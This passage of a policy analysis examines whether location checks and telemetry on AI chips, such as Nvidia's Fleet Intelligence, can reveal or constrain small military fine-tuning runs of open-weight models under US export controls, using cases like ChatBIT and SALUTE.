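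Industry is concerned about cost and about how to apply the rule. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. The figure suggests that the rule is affecting real deals, but some of the delayed deals may only be waiting for licences, because the rule had been in effect for just two and a half weeks.

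Morrison Foerster encourages companies to comment on the threshold and on how the rule adds up linked sites. The firm also calls some of the rule's claims about whether earlier rentals were legal "contestable". Companies have some reason to resent these claims, because the bureau's own opinions had for more than 15 years treated renting computing power as outside its rules.

Before the rule appeared, the American Action Forum, a free-market think tank, warned that the bills then in Congress on remote access and AI exports would probably limit AI development in the United States as well as in hostile countries. That worry is reasonable for a law that burdens every foreign cloud customer. It applies less to the November rule's remote-access clause, which does not restrict most customers, although providers will have to investigate many innocent companies to find the few that need a licence.

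SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese laboratories may respond by training their models in China and running them abroad. The laboratories need not rent any chips themselves to do this. Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick point out that American-owned data centres already rent capacity to companies that offer Chinese models to users around the world. At least 16 providers headquartered outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model. If the customer is an American company, a data centre in Malaysia could rent it 1,000 H100s, all running a DeepSeek model, apparently without needing a licence under the remote-access clause.

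## Working out what location data imply about the computation

If the location check and the registry both worked perfectly, a checker would know that 64 particular chips were in Singapore, where they belonged. The checker would still have to infer what the chips compute, and the strength of that inference depends on the evidence that accompanies the location result. The table compares the main kinds of evidence across the four levels of workload.

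| Evidence | Type | Size | Data | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A location reply | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Location and number of chips | Nothing | An upper limit | Nothing | Nothing |
| An exact site | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Sometimes a hint |
| Operating data, if honest | Usually whether it is training | An estimate | At most the volume | Nothing directly |
| Firmware attestation | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

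### What a reply contains

The signature in a chip's reply depends only on the landmark's random number and the chip's secret key, so a chip training a model returns the same kind of signature as an idle one. A checker who gets a valid reply every hour for 30 days knows that the chip had power and a network connection at those 720 moments, but not whether it was running a workload at any of them.

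The workload might affect the reply time, because a busy server could take slightly longer to pass the messages on. No published work appears to have measured this effect for location checks. The procedure would also tend to hide it, since the landmark keeps only the shortest of about 20 replies. If the workload added a steady 0.1 ms, the chip would look at most 15 km further away, which a checker could easily mistake for a small change in the network route. Even a clear effect would show only that the server was busy.

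Other timing tests are designed to detect training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes work by Monfared and colleagues that uses timing and memory measurements to do this, even when the checker trusts neither the chip nor its server. Those tests run their own probes on the hardware, whereas a location check requires only a signature. Rahman and Tajdari consider registries and location checks "insufficient unless the regulator understands what the chips are doing".

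### An upper limit from the number of chips

Knowing how many chips are at a site limits how much arithmetic they can have done. Suppose a registry lists 10,000 H100s at one site and all of them answer. Over 30 days (2,592,000 seconds), at 40 per cent utilisation and the H100's 16-bit peak speed, they could do:

10,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

At that utilisation, the chips cannot have completed a larger training run within the month. They could have completed any smaller run or been idle all month.

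A cautious checker would assume 100 per cent utilisation, which raises the limit to 2.6 × 10²⁵. The limit also depends on the number format. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) lists the peak speeds of the A100, an older Nvidia chip, as 312 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion with 8-bit integers. The H100 also doubles its speed with 8-bit numbers, so the limit for any format in common use for training is about 5.1 × 10²⁵.

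This helps enforce rules about very large training runs. A US executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025 required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. The 10,000 chips could not have performed that many operations in a month, even at full speed with 8-bit numbers. At 40 per cent utilisation with 16-bit numbers, they would have needed almost ten months.

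The calculated limit depends on the maximum number of chips at a site, but location replies show only the minimum. An unregistered server next to the registered ones would add computing power without ever replying. Satellites can help find large amounts of hidden capacity. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that the smallest facility they can reliably detect is about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. The example is about this size, below which a checker would depend on the registry being complete.

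The limit also applies only to work done on these chips in this month. A developer could spread a training run over several months or sites. A developer could also download a model that took far more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, then fine-tune it at the site with a tiny fraction of that compute. A day's work on the 64-chip Singapore rack came to about 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the month's total could include more than 4,000 jobs of that size.

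Koopmanschap and Barten treat tracking chips and monitoring their use as separate problems. Their survey of eight proposals for international AI agreements lists location registries among the measures that keep new chips from going missing. To monitor what known chips are doing, the proposals rely on other measures, such as inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, and repeating declared computations to see whether the results match.

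### When the exact site suggests a purpose

Knowing which country a chip is in is weak evidence of what it is used for, because a country has many kinds of users. Knowing which building it is in can be much better evidence. In October 2025, NVIDIA (2025) announced seven new AI systems for two US government laboratories, Argonne and Los Alamos. Los Alamos designs nuclear weapons, so learning that a chip is there makes it more likely that the chip is used for weapons work. But the laboratory also does civilian science, so the chip could be used to model the climate or a new battery.

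Timing alone would often be too imprecise to identify the building. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites CSET as saying location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best. A circle of that radius around Los Alamos, which is in thinly populated mountains, might contain few other plausible sites, but one around Argonne, in the Chicago suburbs, would contain a great many commercial buildings. Identifying the exact site would usually require the registry or an inspector.

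Finding a chip in a defence laboratory is stronger evidence of military work than finding one in a commercial data centre is of civilian work, because military customers can rent chips in commercial data centres too.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

A timing check needs software on the server, and that software could collect much more than signatures. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence already runs a small program on each server that sends operating data, such as power draw, temperature and utilisation, to Nvidia's cloud.

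Nvidia presented the service in December 2025 as an opt-in maintenance tool that would help customers spot overheating, wasted capacity and failing parts. Anyone can inspect the agent's code, and the agent can read a chip's settings but not change them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*, Nvidia could not use the service to switch off a chip that turned up in China, but could probably use the data to work out how it got there. By May 2026 the service was generally available and free to data centres and their tenants.

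On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that newer cloud companies outside the United States must use Fleet Intelligence, which it called a tool for verifying the location and identity of customers' products (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). Nvidia said it would also keep checking customers' sites after shipment. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no start date.

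The service already monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is about half a per cent of the world's advanced AI chips, based on an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. The requirement could raise the share considerably, but smugglers will not enrol their chips.

Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists everything the agent collects. The fields fall into a few groups:

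| Group | Examples | What it could reveal about the workload |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Serial number and unique ID of each GPU | Nothing, beyond the chip's peak speed |
| Network | Machine name, private and public internet addresses | Nothing |
| Software versions | Operating system, driver, firmware | Very little |
| Activity | How much of the time the chip's main processing units are busy, and in which number formats | Type and size |
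| Power | Current draw, total energy used, temperature | Type and size |
| Memory and traffic | Memory in use, bytes moved to and from the chip | Type, volume of data, and whether chips are sharing a job |
| Faults | Memory errors, failing connections | Nothing |

The list has no field for the model, the training data, the customer or the purpose. The "identity" that Nvidia says the tool verifies is the product's. If Nscale enrolled the chips in Indonesia that it is reportedly renting to Tencent, the standard fields would identify the chips and machines but not Tencent.

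There is also no field for coordinates or signal delay, so the location estimate must use additional information. The Decoder described signal timing, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system also uses server telemetry. The groups on the customer's dashboard are less useful as evidence, because the customer creates them. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* explains that machines appear as "Unassigned" until someone puts them into a group.

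Both the customer and Nvidia receive the data. *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the records are also used in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. It is unclear how much of the data the auditors would see. An audit of location and identity would not need the power or activity readings, which reveal the most about the workload.

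### Telling training from other work

Training leaves a physical trace because it involves steps that running a finished model doesn't. After running an example through the model, the chip works backwards to calculate how to adjust the model's numbers, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the first step, and then updates them. Rahman and Tajdari reason that training on a given amount of text therefore takes about three times as much energy as running the finished model on it. The chip's power also dips briefly during the update, while it mostly moves numbers in and out of memory.

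Rahman and Tajdari tested whether ordinary telemetry is enough to recognise training. They took nine readings once a second, including power, temperature, utilisation and memory use, during 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU. They built a classifier, a program that learns from examples how to sort new cases into groups. It distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 per cent accuracy. Fleet Intelligence collects equivalents of all nine readings, so the same method could probably work on its data if the agent takes readings often enough.

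Even with 98.2 per cent accuracy, the classifier would produce many false alarms in a large fleet, because it mistook about 3 per cent of other work for training. If 90,000 of the 100,000 chips that Nvidia monitors were not training, it would mislabel about 2,700 of them at any moment. A checker could reduce the false alarms by waiting to see whether the label persisted.

Deliberate disguise is a bigger problem. Rahman and Tajdari tried 20 families of tricks, such as slowing the chip down or mixing training with serving. The hardest to detect were those of a hypothetical evader who had studied the classifier's inner workings. The classifier caught 43 to 87 per cent of these workloads when it had not seen the particular trick before. It caught at least 99.6 per cent of jobs spread over several chips, because the traffic between chips is hard to hide.

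All these results assume that the telemetry is genuine, but the holder controls the server and could invent readings or replay a recording from a permitted job while running another. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping their own current probe around the power cables of an H200. They recorded 930 five-second samples from 17 open models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, serving and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models that were not in its training data. An inspector could trust such a probe more than the holder's software, but someone would have to install and guard one on every chip.

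In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used the same kind of probe differently. The monitor first learned what the holder's declared work (serving a model and sitting idle) looked like, then flagged anything that looked different. In tests on one H200, it flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second periods containing training, including disguised training. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared serving, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

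The method depends on an honest recording of the declared work. When Kimpson added 18 periods of training to the 340 periods that set the alarm threshold, the monitor entirely stopped detecting one kind of hidden training. It raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so the checker would have had no warning of the problem.

Measuring a whole data centre with one power meter would be cheaper. Large training runs alternate about once a second between computing, which takes a lot of power, and exchanging results between chips, which takes less. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that follows this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. In simulations, the program found at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Other machinery with a similar rhythm could also set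 off the alarm.

### Fine-tuning, data and purpose

None of these studies separates fine-tuning from other training. Rahman and Tajdari's "training" group includes 42 runs of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by adjusting only a small set of added parameters and leaving the original model unchanged. Gargiulo and Kulp put full fine-tuning and LoRA in a single group with a third training method. Because the classifiers weren't trained to distinguish fine-tuning from other training, these results don't show whether it is possible to do so.

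In the simulation of a whole data centre, power use fluctuates at 0.3 to 0.7 cycles a second during fine-tuning and 0.5 to 1.5 during other training. A run at 0.4 cycles a second would count as fine-tuning, and one at 0.6 could be either. But these ranges are settings in a model of power use, and the detector was not designed to identify fine-tuning. Kimpson and colleagues included four small fine-tuning jobs in the background of every simulated data centre, whether or not it contained the activity the detector was meant to find, so that the detector would learn to ignore them.

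Power readings might at least distinguish some fine-tuning methods. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a collection of power recordings, shows that the method, the load and the hardware all affect the power trace. For example, QLoRA, which saves memory by compressing the original model, was slower and used more energy than either LoRA or full fine-tuning. A checker who recognised QLoRA would still not know what the model was being adapted to do.

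None of the studies tests whether a checker can tell one purpose from another. If the logistics company's two fine-tuning jobs differed only in what the photographs showed, the chips would perform essentially the same sequence of operations for both. The power traces would still differ, because the energy an operation uses depends slightly on the numbers involved. But a checker would have to know which tiny differences indicated photographs of missile launchers, and distinguish them from the differences between one set of ship photographs and another.

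More detailed signals can sometimes reveal the data a chip is processing. Some models send each piece of text to one of several specialised parts, and Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that reconstructed users' text from a record of which parts handled it. Once-a-second readings of power and temperature contain far less information than such a record. Rahman and Tajdari present this limit as a benefit, because a cloud company could let a regulator recognise training without exposing its customers' data.

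### Estimating how much work the chips did

Telemetry can improve on the upper limit from counting chips, because it replaces the assumed utilisation with a measured one. Fleet Intelligence records the share of time that a chip's tensor cores, the units that do most AI arithmetic, are active. If that share averaged 30 per cent across the Singapore rack for a day, the tensor cores could have done at most:

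64 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 × 86,400 ≈ 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP

This figure is only as reliable as the software that reports the readings.

A checker who distrusts the software could try to estimate the amount of computation from an independent power meter. This is hard because the energy per operation varies a great deal with the number format, the chip's voltage and where the numbers are stored. The chip's holder controls all of these, and the meter can't measure them. A small, inefficient computation can therefore use as much power as a large, efficient one.

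In their paper on covert computing, Kimpson and colleagues worked out how much undeclared computation a holder could hide in this way. There are two constraints, and the tighter one applies. One is energy. The holder can run the declared work as efficiently as possible and spend the energy saved on hidden work, as long as the total still looks plausible for the declared work alone. The other is time, because the hidden work must fit around the declared work:

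hidden work / full capacity ≤ (1 − h) × γ

Here full capacity is the most operations the chips could do in the declared number format, h is the fraction of it that the declared work uses, and γ is how many times faster the chips run in the hidden work's format than in the declared one. If the declared work uses 16-bit numbers and takes half the month, 8-bit work in the other half could include as many operations as a full month of 16-bit work.

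In calculations based on measurements of A100s, a power meter alone could fail to rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of full capacity. This worst case assumes the most favourable conditions for the chip holder, who might not be able to achieve them all at once. A schedule designed to match the expected energy use hid at least 41 per cent. When the checker had much more information, and could for instance repeat the declared work under the same conditions, the figure fell to 5.9 per cent.

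At full capacity, the 10,000 H100s could perform 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP over the month. If the same 5.9 per cent applied to them, about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP could go unnoticed, which is nearly 700 times a day's work on the Singapore rack. So a power meter can be quite good at detecting training but poor at measuring how much computation took place.

### What firmware attestation proves

Fleet Intelligence also uses cryptographic attestation to check each chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it. According to Nvidia, the chip measures its firmware and configuration and signs the measurements with a key that Nvidia can verify. Nvidia's servers compare the measurements with reference values created when the company built the firmware, and return a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand. It works on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the Hopper generation, which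 includes the H100 and H200.

A pass is evidence that the chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware. This makes the other evidence somewhat more credible, because altered firmware could report false readings. But the readings still travel through a server that the holder controls. Rahman and Tajdari list three protections that trustworthy telemetry would need: a way of reading the counters that the holder can't tamper with, signatures on the readings in transit, and proof that the monitoring software itself is unaltered. Checking the chip's firmware provides only part of this protection.

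The firmware check reveals nothing about the training data, because the data are not part of the firmware. An ordinary program later copies them from files into the chip's memory. The logistics company could train its model on container ships and then on missile launchers, and the firmware measurements would stay the same.

If the server could also attest which training program it was running, the checker would know that the job was training but not what data it used, because the company could run the same program for both contracts and change only the folder of photographs it reads. The attestation could include a digital fingerprint of the folder, a short number calculated from its contents. A new fingerprint would show that the photographs had changed, but the checker would need to see them, or trust someone who had, to know what they depicted. An honest company that added last week's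 pictures of the port would also produce a new fingerprint.

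## Testing location checks against a small conversion run

A conversion run can take place on chips that never move, so a location check could affect it only by limiting how many chips someone can get. How much that limit matters depends on how many chips the run needs. The military adaptations that researchers have described publicly seem to need a few chips for anywhere from minutes to days.

### Estimating the size of a run

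A common rule of thumb gives the amount of arithmetic in a training run:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The parameters are the numbers that make up the model. A token is a piece of text, on average about three quarters of an English word. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward step takes about four more.

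Turning the result into a time requires some assumptions:

- The run updates every parameter. LoRA would need closer to four operations per parameter than six.
- The model sees each token once. A second pass through the data would double the work.
- The texts are fairly short. The rule ignores the work of comparing tokens with each other, which grows with the length of the text.
- The chips are H100s running at 40 per cent of their 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations a second.
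- The developer loses no time to loading data, testing the model or repeating a failed run.

The table applies the rule to three runs. The last column compares them with the 10,000-H100 site from the previous section, which can do about 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a month.

| Parameters | Tokens | Total FLOP | Chips and time | Share of the large site's month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion | 50 million | 3.9 × 10¹⁸ | 8 H100s, about 20 minutes | 1 part in 2.6 million (1 second of work) |
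| 70 billion | 100 million | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ | 8 H100s, 3.7 hours | 1 part in 240,000 (11 seconds) |
| 37 billion active | 100 billion | 2.2 × 10²² | 758 H100s, 21 hours | 1 part in 460 (94 minutes) |

The third model sends each token to a few of its many specialised parts. Only the parameters a token passes through, called the active parameters, count towards the arithmetic. The 758 chips are the most H100s a data centre can supply to Chinese companies without a licence under the November 2026 rule.

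Memory can be a tighter limit than arithmetic. Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, to hold the parameter, its latest adjustment and some running averages. The 13-billion-parameter model needs about 210 gigabytes, which fits within the 640 gigabytes on eight H100s. The 70-billion-parameter model needs about 1,120 gigabytes, so its developer would have to use more chips, move some of the data into the server's ordinary memory, or use LoRA. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists 8 to 64 of the older A100 chips as standard for training a 70-billion-parameter model on human feedback, a related but more demanding job.

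Inactive parameters take up memory too. If the third model had 671 billion parameters in total, like DeepSeek's V3, updating them all in the usual way would take at least 135 H100s, which is still well below 758. The other two runs each need no more than a few servers.

The times are rough, but large errors would not change the conclusion for the smallest run. That run would take just under a day on the same eight chips even if the texts were four times as long as assumed, the developer made five passes through them, and the chips ran at 12 per cent of their peak speed instead of 40.

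Experiments can add much more than that. *Beyond LoRA vs. Full Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares ways of fine-tuning small models for civilian tasks. Each run took about two to six hours on one chip. The original set of experiments, including all the trials of different settings, took roughly 2,500 H100-hours, enough to occupy eight H100s for 13 days. That is about 1/3,000 of the large site's monthly chip-hours, so even a developer who needed hundreds of attempts would barely affect the site's total.

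### ChatBIT

The smallest run in the table is modelled on ChatBIT, an early military adaptation of a civilian language model. In *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) described how they made it from LLaMA-13B, Meta's 13-billion-parameter model. They collected about 100,000 dialogue records online and fine-tuned the model to answer questions about military intelligence drawn from public sources. Some of the researchers worked at institutes of the Academy of Military Sciences, the Chinese military's leading research body. Reuters made the work widely known that November in a report carried by The Japan Times (2024).

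The table's total of 50 million tokens is based on an assumed 500 tokens per record. Reuters could not confirm ChatBIT's capabilities or computing power, according to Pakistan Today, so the 20 minutes is an estimate of what such a run would need. The real run may have taken longer or used different chips. The estimate for eight A100s is a little over an hour.

*PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) gives the base model's training data as one trillion tokens. By the same rule of thumb, Meta had already used about 7.8 × 10²² FLOP to train the base model, or 20,000 times the estimate for the conversion.

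ChatBIT shows that military researchers could adapt a published model with little data, but it is weak evidence that the result was useful. In a comparison by Zhang and colleagues, ChatBIT scored 2.4 points higher on BLEU and 1.6 to 3.2 points higher on three versions of ROUGE than Vicuna-13B, a civilian chatbot built on the same base. Both metrics measure how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. These are modest gains over a model from 2023, though Cheung, an analyst at the Jamestown Foundation, calls ChatBIT powerful. Cheung is more convincing in calling Meta's licence terms "paper tigers", because they forbade military use but Meta had no practical way to enforce them against the Chinese military.

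### Cases from 2025 and 2026

The best public figures for a military conversion come from South Korea. Park, In and colleagues (2026), in *SALUTE*, adapted Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to answer questions about military doctrine and defence news. The researchers came from two universities and Hanwha Systems, a defence company. They used only public documents and reported the computing time for each stage:

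| Stage | Nvidia B200 chips | Hours | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading defence documents | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Learning to follow instructions, first round | 2 | 40 | 80 |
| Learning to follow instructions, second round | 2 | 11 | 22 |
| Learning which answers people prefer | 3 | 20 | 60 |
| Total | | 73 | 166 |

Because the B200 is faster than the H100, the 166 chip-hours are equivalent to about 380 H100-hours, or two days on eight H100s. The adapted model beat the standard Qwen3-8B on all eight types of question in the researchers' own test. On multiple-choice questions about military concepts, for example, its score rose from 74 to 86 per cent.

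We can also check the rule of thumb against these figures. The first stage used about 117 million tokens, which for 8 billion parameters comes to 5.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Four hours of B200 time at full speed would provide 3.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the chips ran at only about 17 per cent of their peak. That percentage is approximate because the researchers rounded their times, but the 40 per cent used in the earlier estimates looks too high for a small job that nobody has tuned for speed.

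Training the model on the defence documents took only 4 of the 166 chip-hours. Most of the rest went to teaching it to answer well, using several times more general examples than military ones so that it would keep its other abilities. An estimate based only on the military documents would therefore miss most of the training. The total excludes the computing that Park and colleagues used to write the practice questions with other language models.

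An American company has done something similar on a larger scale. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, a 20-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had published, on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites, with ten passes through the data. If each record had 500 tokens and all 20 billion parameters were active, the run would take about three and a half days on eight H100s. This probably overstates the computation, because the model uses only some of its parameters for each token. The team also made more than 40 full runs, mostly with a single pass each to save computing power. On the same assumptions, 40 single passes would take two weeks.

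FitzGerald and colleagues present their model as matching GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, on military tasks. They compared the two models on four sets of questions at three levels of reasoning effort. Their model won three of the twelve comparisons, lost two and tied seven. But a tie means only that the difference was not statistically significant, and the cyber test had only 142 questions. On that test, their model made more errors than GPT-5 at low and medium effort and fewer at high effort, with wide margins of error throughout. The results suggest that a small model can be very good at narrow military tasks, but they are much weaker evidence that it can replace a leading model in cyber operations.

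The French project described in *O_FT@EvalLLM2025* (2025) adapted a 7-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral to the defence domain, improving its knowledge of defence without making it worse at general tasks. These later projects all came from the United States or countries it treats as friendly, and nothing suggests that they broke any rule. A conversion run may be ordinary work for a defence contractor.

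Reporting on the recent Chinese cases includes fewer figures. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents on distillation, which means training a smaller model on a stronger model's answers. Researchers in one military intelligence and cyber unit had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that it could work entirely inside military networks. Other researchers used distillation to shrink image-processing models until they could run on drones. The stronger model can run on its American owner's chips, where a location check would show nothing unusual.

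IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes military procurement notices from a congressional report. In one from October 2024, the military sought models from the Chinese developer Zhipu to run on a military office network, where staff could adapt them for local use. The notices suggest that demand for conversion has moved beyond research papers, though they don't show that anyone adapted the models.

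### The same run in four settings

Suppose someone wants to carry out the smallest of the three runs for a weapons programme that export controls are meant to hinder. The table assumes that the location system and the registry work as designed.

| Who has the chips | What a location check would report | Would it stop or delay the run? | What would it expose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A local company in a permitted country | All chips in place | No | Nothing |
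| A foreign tenant in a permitted country, below the remote-access threshold | All chips in place | No | Nothing |
| A laboratory in a barred country with eight diverted chips | Probably eight missing chips | Only if it made the chips harder to get | The diversion, but not the run |
| An organisation in a barred country with 10,000 diverted chips | Thousands of missing chips | It might prevent the cluster, but hardly affect a small run | The diversion, and perhaps the buyer |

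A company in Singapore owns a server with eight H100s, downloads a published model and fine-tunes it for an undisclosed customer. The chips respond to the landmark server as quickly as they did the day before. Adding more landmarks or checking every minute would not reveal this work, because the chips are where they should be. The location records would look the same if the company were doing lawful work for Singapore's own armed forces, as Hanwha Systems might for South Korea's.

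In one scenario, a Shanghai company rents the 64-chip Singapore rack through a subsidiary. The smallest run would take about two and a half minutes on the rack, and the arithmetic for the 70-billion-parameter run would take less than half an hour. The third run would take about ten days if the rack had enough memory. If it didn't, the tenant could rent up to 758 H100s and finish within a day, and the data centre still wouldn't need a licence under the remote-access clause. The tenant could also do one run after another without crossing the threshold.

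Avellar and Grunewald note another rule that might apply. Americans who provide services for training AI models may need a licence if they know the work supports weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence for organisations based in embargoed countries. An American engineer at the data centre could break this rule by helping the tenant, but the location records don't show what the engineer knows about the work.

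A location check can help detect the diversion of even a few chips. If a laboratory in Shenzhen bought eight H100s that a reseller was supposed to deliver to Bangkok, it would have good reason to keep them off the internet, so the landmark server would probably receive no reply. If the registry listed the chips and gave a delivery date, the missing replies would eventually prompt an investigation of the reseller.

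The investigation might well come too late to affect the run. If the reseller claims that customs has delayed the chips for two weeks, the laboratory could install them in that time and repeat all of Park and colleagues' training several times. Even a prompt alarm would not reveal where the chips were, and the Chip Security Act would not give investigators a way to switch them off. Investigators could still prosecute the reseller and perhaps stop the next shipment. But recovering the chips would not undo the run, because the finished model would be a file that the laboratory could copy in minutes.

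A check could have more effect before the run, by making resellers less willing to risk selling the chips. At the earlier assumed price of $40,000 a chip, eight chips cost $320,000. If the risk of getting caught doubled the price, the laboratory would need another $320,000. That could put off a university group, but probably not a well-funded military programme.

Location checks are much better suited to detecting a large diverted cluster. Ten thousand missing chips would leave a large gap in the registry, and transit and repairs could hardly account for all of them. A smuggler would probably also need several shipments and resellers, any of which could expose the scheme. In Tavenner's interview, Feldgoise says the goal of enforcement is to detect and disrupt large smuggling rings, since preventing all smuggling would be impossible.

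Success against the cluster would do little about a conversion run on it. If investigators stopped nine tenths of the shipments, the buyer would still have 1,000 H100s and could finish the largest of the three runs in about 16 hours. The smallest would need less than 1 per cent of the chips that remained. But the loss would matter a great deal to someone training a strong base model from scratch. For a model with 37 billion active parameters and an assumed 15 trillion tokens, the times would be:

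| H100s | Training the base model | The 100-billion-token conversion |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 days | 94 minutes |
| 1,000 | 14 weeks | 16 hours |
| 8 | 33 years | 81 days |

The last row counts only arithmetic, since eight chips would not have enough memory. The times also assume a single successful attempt, and a developer of base models needs many experiments first. Losing most of the cluster could therefore set the developer back by months.

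### Whether fewer chips would still constrain conversion

The best case for location checks is that they could weaken military models without anyone detecting a conversion run. A converted model usually inherits most of its ability from its base model. If better enforcement leaves barred countries with fewer chips, their developers will train weaker base models for their militaries to convert. These countries will also have less computing power for experiments and for running the converted models.

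Some evidence suggests that the shortage of chips is holding Chinese developers back. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, describes a possible lag of up to nine months behind competitors and lists export controls among the pressures on Chinese laboratories. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from the commission that advises Congress on economic and security relations with China, says controls have constrained the country "to some extent". A second Reuters investigation, in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), describes Chinese organisations using the output of American models partly to offset the chip restrictions. They would have less reason to do this if they had all the chips they wanted.

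This evidence concerns export controls as a whole. Location checks would only improve their enforcement, so they could account for at most part of the gap. The checks would also take time to have an effect, because the Chip Security Act would mostly not cover chips already abroad. Epoch AI's median estimate is that China already had 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

Those chips alone are enough for a very large number of small runs. Even if enforcement removed 99 per cent of them, 6,600 would remain, enough for 825 servers with eight chips each. Any one of those servers could do the smallest run in about 20 minutes. Removing that many chips would greatly hinder anyone trying to build a leading model, but a military laboratory would still have many ways to get one server.

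The laboratory does not have to use American chips either. The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute's *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes further training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. The institute's purpose was civilian, to improve the model at operations research, the mathematics of scheduling, transport and similar planning problems. The model's average score on such problems rose from 70 to 77 per cent.

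Huawei's chips ran at under 12 per cent of their peak speed with a published training recipe, and the institute had to rewrite much of the underlying software to reach 34 per cent. Developers without Nvidia's chips and well-established software face this kind of extra work, but the institute published code with its results, so others may not have to repeat all of it. American location checks would have no bearing on such a run, because they do not cover Huawei's chips.

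The biggest weakness in the best case is that the converter doesn't need to train the base model. Many developers publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and change. ChatBIT began with a model from Meta, and the American, Korean and French projects began with models from OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral.

US export rules now offer even less control over the models themselves. The AI Diffusion Rule had created an export classification for AI model weights (a model's parameters). According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule removed that classification along with most of the older rule. Customs officers can stop chips much more easily than files, so focusing on chips may be sensible, but it makes the US rely more on chip controls.

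A nine-month gap would still matter for tasks that need the strongest models. Cyber operations are probably the best example, because a slightly better model may find a flaw that defenders have not yet fixed. But the gap may also be smallest in cyber operations. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the Select Committee on the CCP, cites an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had considered Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Zhipu was on the Entity List at the time. According to the report, the safeguards on Zhipu's model could be removed for "a few thousand dollars in compute".

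If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, $3,000 would buy 1,000 H100-hours, more than twice what Park and colleagues' training would have taken on H100s. The smallest run in the first table would cost about $8. Prices vary, but a limited supply of chips would have to raise them enormously before anyone with a military budget struggled to pay.

A base model that is nine months older may be good enough for simpler tasks, such as answering questions from manuals. FitzGerald and colleagues' results support this, with the reservations above. Their converted model can also run without controlled chips, since the base model generated 95 tokens a second on a high-end laptop and 23 on a MacBook Air. A military that wanted to serve a much larger model to thousands of people at once would need many more chips, so a shortage could constrain it.

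The strength of the indirect constraint also depends on whether developers keep publishing their best models. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. This would hardly affect the Chinese military, which could presumably still get the models from Chinese companies. *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military* (Nellis, 2026) reports a congressional chairman's allegation that models have already passed from a civilian developer to the military. Barred countries without strong developers of their own, such as Iran and North Korea, could be worse off. If other countries' developers also stopped publishing, these countries would have to steal a strong model, convert an older one or gather enough chips to train their own, and location checks would make gathering the chips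 harder.

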